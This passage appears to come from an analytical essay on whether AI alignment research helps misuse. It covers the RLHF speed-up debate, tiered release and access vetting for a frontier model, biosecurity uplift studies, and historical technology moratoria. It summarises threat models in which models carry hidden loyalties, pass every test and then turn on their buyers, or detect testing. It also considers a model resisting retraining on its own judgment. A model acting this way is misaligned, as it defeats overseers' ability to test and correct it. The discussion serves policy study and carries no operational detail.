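A model's owner can also impose views on it. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon shifted. Ball and Hackemann attribute the change mainly to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Changing the system prompt is quicker and cheaper than RLHF, but it works only because post-training has already taught the model to follow instructions. It also had a presumably unintended effect, as Grok praised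 Hitler after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect".

Alignment research is probably only partly to blame for this, since governments can shape AI without it. *State media control influences large language models (2026)* describes an experiment in which further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about them in Chinese than in English. In these cases the slant came from the data. A government can also block the models it dislikes, as China blocks Western ones. But a country that relied on blocking alone would have no chatbots. By November 2025, according to CEIAS, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch. Alignment methods probably let China have both censorship and a chatbot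 industry, though they didn't give it the wish to censor.

### Did RLHF bring powerful AI sooner?

A company that sells a chatbot needs much the same control over it as a censor does. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by producing offensive text. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in AI safety feared that their own field had helped start a race.

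This is the speed-up effect: if safety research makes AI more useful, it attracts money, and the money brings dangerous systems sooner.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never regarded RLHF as a complete solution. It relies on people to judge what an AI does, and he expected it to fail when the consequences became too hard to judge, or when a system behaved well until it could do serious harm. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges or debate each other in front of them. Those remedies also involve learning from expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical for more mundane reasons. RLHF was the first step toward these remedies. It also gave researchers a real system whose failures they could study,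 and practice in turning theory into working software.

He gave several reasons for thinking that the cost was small:

- RLHF did not matter much to companies' profits at the time. Training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.
- Other people would have developed it anyway, and this became more certain as time went on.
- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so one should expect their accidental contribution to progress to be small.
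- Holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI, and progress would then come faster and more abruptly once they found out.

In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two guesses are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

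Christiano also compared delaying AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes new ones. The comparison is fair if the aim is to make AI go well once it arrives. It is less fair to people who want AI stopped, just as someone who only wanted lower taxes might be happy for them to hurt. A commenter made a similar point about abrupt progress, asking whether such progress might be better if everyone then decided not to rush ahead. The value of a delay depends on what people would do with it, so a donor who thinks a ban is feasible should consider even a short speed-up more harmful than Christiano does.

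Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered to profits. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, which dated from 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. He also questioned whether others would have done the same, pointing out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

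### ChatGPT without RLHF

Christiano replied that people were excited about ChatGPT because it was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversation would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* produced two pieces of evidence about this. The first is a comparison of two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and outputs that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had tested 002 several times found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the day it came out.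 But OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, including the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

The other was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which quickly became notorious for its hostility to users. The independent writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. Habryka inferred that the next best method produced an "economically unviable" product, which would mean that RLHF had mattered a great deal. This would be the best evidence for Habryka's side if Gwern guessed right. Even then, one rushed product is a poor guide to what a company could have achieved with another year of work.

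Christiano argued in the thread that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had made ChatGPT, would obviously have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial AI.

Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, is most of what any scientist achieves. He is right that the critic's dilemma is too simple. But "somebody else would have done it" reduces the credit as well as the blame, which the critic noticed and defenders of dual-use research often miss. Christiano's defense requires that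 RLHF arrived early enough to help alignment but not early enough to speed up the race much. He has to argue for this, though it is possible, because a small field may gain more from a year's head start than a large industry does.

The two men disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that figure. He thought an increase of this size might bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

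All of these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and they cover the effects that are easiest to count. Christiano thought the larger effect was probably the number of people ChatGPT drew into the field. Cloud companies' capital spending has risen since early 2023, which makes Habryka's worry about the race look better founded than it did then, although nobody can say how much of that spending is due to ChatGPT, let alone to RLHF.

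### Can anyone measure the speed-up effect?

Christiano's argument about numbers is weaker than it was. *Whose Safety? (2026)* counts papers at machine-learning and AI ethics conferences and finds that safety research grew from 34 accepted papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share is still small, but it is about thirteen times what it was in 2020.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They collected the results of a few dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. Then they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests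 of how well chat models satisfy human preferences, the correlations were 79% and 62%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure "alignment with human preferences" was hardly distinguishable from general ability.

The correlation across models would also appear if capable models are simply better at pleasing people, whoever developed them and however they did it, so it doesn't prove that alignment research speeds up AI. But Ren and colleagues do show that a company can make a bigger model, watch its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. A grant for "alignment" may therefore pay for ordinary product development, and the donor could not tell from the grant's own measure of success.

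More recent work checks for the opposite problem, that safety methods make models worse. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and developers are more willing to adopt a method if the tax is low. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* tests a method that adds artificial documents to the training data, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures (2026)* uses AI agents to search for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, and checks that models keep their abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. These checks would detect damage in those areas, but they don't measure whether a method makes a model easier to sell, which was the complaint about RLHF.

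The complaint may apply more widely in future. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* suggests that alignment problems are partly a bottleneck to capability, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research or in a product. If so, an alignment method could greatly speed up development without affecting any test score, by making companies willing to let AI systems work on their own. The same method might also prevent those systems from doing harm.

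### When publishing helps defenders

Ziegler and colleagues published their method together with code, small trained models and some of the raters' choices. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe assess decisions to publish by asking whether a publication does more for people who want to misuse the knowledge or for people who want to protect against misuse. The answer depends partly on whether the attackers would have found it out anyway, which side is better able to understand and apply it, and whether an effective defence can be found.

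Computer security researchers have long disclosed flaws, which often helps defenders more than attackers because the manufacturer can write a patch and users can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same is true in their field, where there may be no patch. For example, if somebody publishes a way to write more persuasive propaganda, no software update can protect the people who read it.

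Whether it is safer to publish RLHF or keep it secret depends on the danger. If the danger is loss of control, a safety method protects people only if the developers of powerful AI use it. Careless developers need it most, so secrecy would defeat the purpose. If the danger is misuse by a developer or a government, the potential misusers have excellent engineers who can apply a published method within months, and the defences against them are weak. Ball and Hackemann want better tests for political bias and a variety of competing models, but neither would help people much if their government has blocked the competing models.

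But secrecy would not have kept RLHF from those users for long. Christiano called it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that nobody would use the method because nobody had thought of it. The basic ingredients were already public, and the commercial reward for combining them was large. Publishing looks like the right decision in this case, mostly because the misusers would soon have had the method anyway. The argument would be much weaker for a discovery that only one team was likely to make in the next ten years.

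It also matters whether defenders use what others publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research (2026)*, which examines the papers cited in 37 overviews of AI security, argues that researchers may have too little incentive to work on defences compared with attacks. In such a field, a new method of attack can be public for some time before anyone finds a defence.

Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published their finding that the reversal worked, but withheld operational detail and briefed the White House science office. They also proposed restricting the use of such software. Some users would join a waiting list and have their credentials checked before getting access to risky models, data or code. Other users would send requests to a server that limited what the software would generate and how much of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules could be premature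 until someone had shown that the software makes weapons easier to develop.

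## One model released in two forms: limiting who can misuse AI

Some of the strongest general AI models now come with user checks and limits like those Urbina and Ekins proposed for drug-discovery software. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and those who want it for security or biomedical work have to apply.

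### How Anthropic divides access

Customers send requests to computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs and never receive the model's weights, so Anthropic can put filters between the user and the model. Some of these are classifiers, programs that check exchanges for signs of dangerous work. When Anthropic first released a model in two forms, in June 2026, the safeguards on the public version passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that some of the questions would be harmless.

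In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The safeguards may have improved very fast, or commercial pressure may have influenced the decision, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

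The restrictions have little effect on most users. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A virologist whose whole job falls inside the restricted area would be affected much more than these average scores suggest.

Security workers apply through a scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

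| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Attacking systems with permission, writing tools for such tests | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
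| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual who applies for the lowest level needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the work. Every level includes Mythos, so a lone researcher can get it, although the November announcement mentions only organisations. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and must provide evidence of real security work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level. All three levels forbid extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

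OpenAI has a comparable scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted service to selected institutions under contract and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. Applicants for its trusted access must prove who they are and where they work, and OpenAI wants their research purpose to fit the institution's mission. The emphasis on institutions makes this stricter than Anthropic's lowest level for security work, which freelancers can join, and excludes competent biologists who have no institution.

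Both companies check identity and professional need because they can't check motives. A request to test a power company's network reads the same whether it comes from the power company's security team or an extortionist, so the identity check supplies information missing from the request. These checks are less effective against insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed most such checks.

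### The risk assessment behind the restrictions

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

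Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, applies both. Anthropic could not say with full confidence that the model had CB-1 capabilities, but treated it as if it did. It judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible" with classifiers, access controls, payments to people who report flaws, and protection against theft of the weights in place. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2.

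Much of the evidence came from specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The testers found that the model made optimistic plans and revised them when challenged, so users who knew enough to challenge it caught mistakes that others carried forward. If that holds generally, the model helps skilled users more than it helps beginners.

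Version 5.2 did somewhat better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a scientific problem. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2. He complains that nobody has said what score would have met that threshold, and he is not convinced that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

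His complaint matters for tiered access because developers use such tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model. A company that underestimates a model will give the dangerous version to too many people.

### Having the technology and being allowed to use it

The claim that any friendly AI can be exploited may mean that a malicious customer can exploit it, or that its builder can. Releasing the model in two forms is a fairly good answer to the first concern. A criminal with a Fable subscription can use one of the most capable models in the world, but not for everything it can do. The builder has separated access to the technology from permission to use it in dangerous ways, an option the 2011 debate hardly considered.

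The safeguards are also a product of safety research. For a model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, its developer has to be able to make the model and its filters work as intended. People worried that this skill could be misused, but it can also prevent misuse, at least by outsiders.

The separation works by making the model obey somebody other than its user. In Christiano's terms, a model that refuses a paying customer's request is, in that exchange, aligned with the developer and not the customer. Tiered access therefore deals with the greedy or malicious user Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell worried about in 2011, but it does not address concerns about the developer, because it gives the developer more control.

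This approach also fails once the weights leave the developer's control. A thief who copied them could run the model with no identity checks or monitoring. Most criminal groups would find such a theft difficult, but a foreign intelligence service has more to spend on it. In late November, Anthropic gave the need for better security as one reason for delaying its next model.

Someone who wants to misuse a restricted model may do as well by waiting for an open-weight equivalent as by stealing it. If Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities held for April's Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026, giving defenders half a year's head start. Anthropic had meanwhile extended Project Glasswing, its scheme for protecting important software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Half a year helps a good deal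 in cybersecurity, because people can find and repair software flaws in that time, but it helps less in biology, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

People can also defeat or remove safeguards, and in June Anthropic itself called breaking its cybersecurity ones "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### How much does AI help people with harmful aims?

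This effort is worthwhile only if the unrestricted model would make a difference to a criminal. The best experiment so far on beginners in biology found that AI made less difference than many people expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

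For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together resembled making a common gene-therapy virus from its known genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. They had to work out the procedures and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

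The main measure was success in all three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) achieved, a difference that chance easily explains. In one of these tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

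Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with access to AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weaker than it sounds because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results give some confidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times as capable on a typical task, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit, which might still be dangerous if many people received it.

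The trial also can't show what later models do. Its participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. In the genetic work, their most common problem with AI was that it supplied wrong sequences and materials, an error that newer models may make less often. And the trial tested untrained people working alone. A group with one competent biologist would already have the manual skill that most participants lacked, and would be more likely to notice a wrong answer. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". On the other hand, the trial gave its novices a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

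Cybersecurity is different because it requires no physical work, so an AI agent can do much of the job itself. In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had limited technical skill and found no new flaws, but AI gave them the reach of a larger and more skilled team. The victims had left the devices reachable from the internet with weak passwords, and when a target was properly defended, the attacker usually gave up and tried another. The case is evidence that ordinary commercial models already help criminals. It also suggests that basic precautions by the victims would have done as much good as restrictions on the models.

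### The people whom access limits do not stop

During training, Anthropic's developers keep a third form of the model, a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that no customer can buy. They need it to measure what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. Someone at the company must decide who may use this version and for what.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined the danger from such people. They note that anyone who seizes a country needs a great deal of help, because soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out orders, and they can refuse. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. They argue that if future AI, more broadly capable than people, could do the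 work of soldiers and officials, a very small group or one person could take power even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen.

A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. He could do this openly, one department at a time, with efficiency as the excuse. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. For instance, military robots could pass every test and then turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use those systems' superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could resist them.

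Each of these requires AI that reliably does what its masters want. This is the political form of dripgrind's worry about IBM, and the strongest version of the misuse argument, because an access scheme doesn't restrict the people who run it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against helping anyone, including the company's own leaders, seize power. They also want developers to have models audited for secret loyalties and to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. They don't conclude that alignment research should stop.

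Anthropic has gone some way towards the first of these by counting a takeover by the company itself among the worst catastrophes in its constitution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which presumably includes secret loyalties, is low. But a company's assurance about its own leaders deserves less trust than its assurance about its customers, and an auditor whom those leaders can dismiss adds little. Even an independent auditor would struggle, because frontier models can often detect tests.

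Sharing the strongest systems partly conflicts with the purpose of the two-form release, which is to keep the dangerous version from most people. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and outside researchers could have the dangerous version while the public does not. A few dozen such holders would make exclusive control much harder without giving every extortionist access, but someone could steal or leak the model from any of them.

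Relying on the state to prevent misuse is awkward because the state could also misuse AI itself. The US government already has a say in who uses these models. Mythos 5 became unavailable in 2026 under export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Officials could use the same power that keeps a model from criminals and foreign spies to deny it to the opposition's lawyers or reserve it for their own agencies. Closer oversight by a legislature or the courts reduces that risk, but giving the executive alone more oversight may increase it.

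For now, there is good reason to expect soldiers to remain a check, because armies consist of people, most weapons need people to operate them, and generals are slow to hand weapons over to software. This expectation becomes weaker if one country automates its forces and its rivals feel they must follow. The third route, in which a few people have a great advantage in planning and hacking, also depends less on robots, though a clever plan still has to get past many armed people.

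The hardest objection concerns the other danger, loss of control. A model that refuses to help its developers seize power has to judge when they are doing so, and it may judge wrongly. If it also resisted retraining because it suspected a plot, honest engineers could not correct it either. Developers can avoid this by training the model to refuse to help but accept retraining. Plotters would then start by retraining it, so the refusal protects people only if retraining needs the approval of several people outside the plot.

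## Earlier halts: recombinant DNA, biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles

Tiered access governs a model that already exists, but Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop earlier. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000) argued that humanity should give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for him included machines as intelligent as people. It frightened him most that all three could produce things that copy themselves.

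He first considered milder remedies. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and he thought a defensive shield against any of these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technology itself. That left relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He wrote that developing them would have taken an enormous effort, but that other countries and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer not developing them. This is an older form of the misuse argument against Friendly AI, though Joy applied it to a whole technology rather than to safety research.

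He expected a wider relinquishment to be hard to verify, and said verification would get harder as forbidden work became harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case because atomic tests are conspicuous and instruments can measure radioactivity. Companies everywhere would pursue the three technologies he discussed for profit, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses, which would want to protect their secrets.

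The Extropy Institute, a think tank that wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, replied within weeks. Its *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) put the chance of a worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, since six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical and military benefits. It argued that a partial relinquishment would be worse than none, "disarming the responsible" and leaving the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian, so open societies should move faster to have defences ready. It also objected on moral grounds that sick people would die while they waited for cures. However, it accepted that developers might voluntarily give up particular dangerous designs where safer ones existed.

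The objection that only the scrupulous would comply assumes that cheating benefits the cheater. It often does with weapons, but someone who cheated by building a superintelligence that nobody can control would die along with everyone else, as commenters told dripgrind in 2011. Anyone who believed he could control it would still have a reason to cheat, so the objection still applies to AI, though less strongly than to weapons.

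The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted AI research to stop, cited as precedents China's abandonment of ocean voyages in the 1400s, Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, and modern decisions to give up the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These examples are poor support for a lasting ban, because China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and manufacturers had substitutes for DDT and CFCs. The sociologist James Hughes objected to the example of biological weapons because the countries that gave them up kept vaccines, whereas no clear line separates safe AI research from dangerous AI research. The world seems never to have given up a general-purpose technology for good.

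Three narrower halts make better evidence, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite them.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1979

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, by joining DNA from different organisms, and to have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague called to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other laboratories soon found easier ways to join DNA, and the worry spread.

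In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

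There were no inspections, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the halt on recombinant DNA experiments was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Berg organised the halt, so he isn't a neutral witness, but historians have had fifty years to find a breach.

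The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive if they escaped, which Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to use. NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and any institution that received NIH funding had to follow them.

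The halt was easy to keep partly because the field was small. Seven scientists had worked out the proposal in one day, and two of the people who signed it, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the basic method, so the leading competitors were inside the agreement. Many of the others depended on NIH, which supported some European laboratories as well as American ones. A researcher who defied the letter faced no formal penalty but would soon need another grant. (The US government later used its money more directly, when it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous.)

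The biologists also knew that they would be able to resume their work. The letter covered two kinds of experiment and proposed a meeting to reconsider them. Berg says the participants also wanted the science to move forward and didn't want to leave the rules to others. This fits the finding in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that scientists and companies are more likely to restrain themselves when the field is small, the risk is salient and the government looks ready to step in. A longer halt would have been harder to maintain. At Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and another organiser asked him what had changed in six months.

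Money was already involved. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, the team kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

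The recombinant DNA guidelines were strictest about natural DNA from higher organisms, so Genentech lawfully avoided the strictest rules by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, and it won the race to produce human insulin. Rules that restrict one method encourage people to find another. A training threshold for AI would presumably encourage companies to improve their models in other ways if they can.

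NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and by September 1979 Genentech was announcing medicines made by genetic engineering. The feared germs never appeared. Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI to see whether it deserved its reputation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that the dangers were "effectively nonexistent", though experts disagree about whether scientists should have known that at the time. She credits the meeting with improving laboratory safety and, plausibly, averting regulation.

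Asilomar shows that competing scientists can stop together for a few months, but not that a halt can contain a real danger, because recombinant DNA turned out to pose hardly any. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents the choice over recombinant DNA as a parallel for AI, but Berg doubted that the model would work on questions involving a lot of economic self-interest. Asilomar is also no precedent for preventing misuse, because David Baltimore excluded military uses of gene splicing from the discussion when he opened the meeting.

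### The Biological Weapons Convention

By then the Soviet Union was secretly organising a programme to put the new biology to military use.

President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its armed forces saw little need for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, and has no end date. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) gives the number of member states as 188.

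The convention has no inspections. A government that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Joy's rule explains much of the difficulty, since members may keep germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, and the same building and equipment can be legal or illegal depending on the owner's intent.

The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972, became one of its three depositaries, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was hidden within Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s, supposedly to make medicines and vaccines. By the highest estimates, the programme employed 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s, at dozens of civilian and army sites.

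The first strong clue was an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. Proof of the wider programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private and secured visits to several sites in 1991, where their hosts evaded many questions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia has never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

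A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Without inspections, the Americans could neither prove that the Soviets were cheating nor convince them that the United States was complying.

Joy's critics were right that only the scrupulous would comply. This went on for nearly twenty years, but the disaster they predicted from partial relinquishment didn't happen. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty came into force. This is weaker evidence for the convention than it seems, because such attacks were also rare before 1975 and the Soviet Union had to fear nuclear retaliation. The same fear made it fairly safe for the United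 States to keep its promise while the Soviet Union broke its own. A country that kept a promise not to build superintelligence might have no such protection against a rival that secretly built one it could control.

When Joy made his proposal, diplomats were negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and American biodefence research. Joy had expected his own proposal to meet the objection about secrecy.

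### The missile treaty of 1987

American and Soviet leaders accepted far more intrusion over missiles. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which forbade both countries to possess, produce or flight-test ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. It had no end date either.

By the deadline of June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Inspectors from each side visited the other's declared bases and factories to count what was there, then watched the destruction. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, a maximum of 185.

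The most difficult site was a factory at Votkinsk, in central Russia. It assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one stage closely resembled a stage of a banned missile. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for years and watched its gate day and night. They could measure what came out and X-ray large containers. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in return. With enough access, inspectors can sometimes tell forbidden work from permitted work even when the two look alike from outside.

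Neither side gave up much. Both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, including missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and the treaty let them remove the warheads before destroying the missiles.

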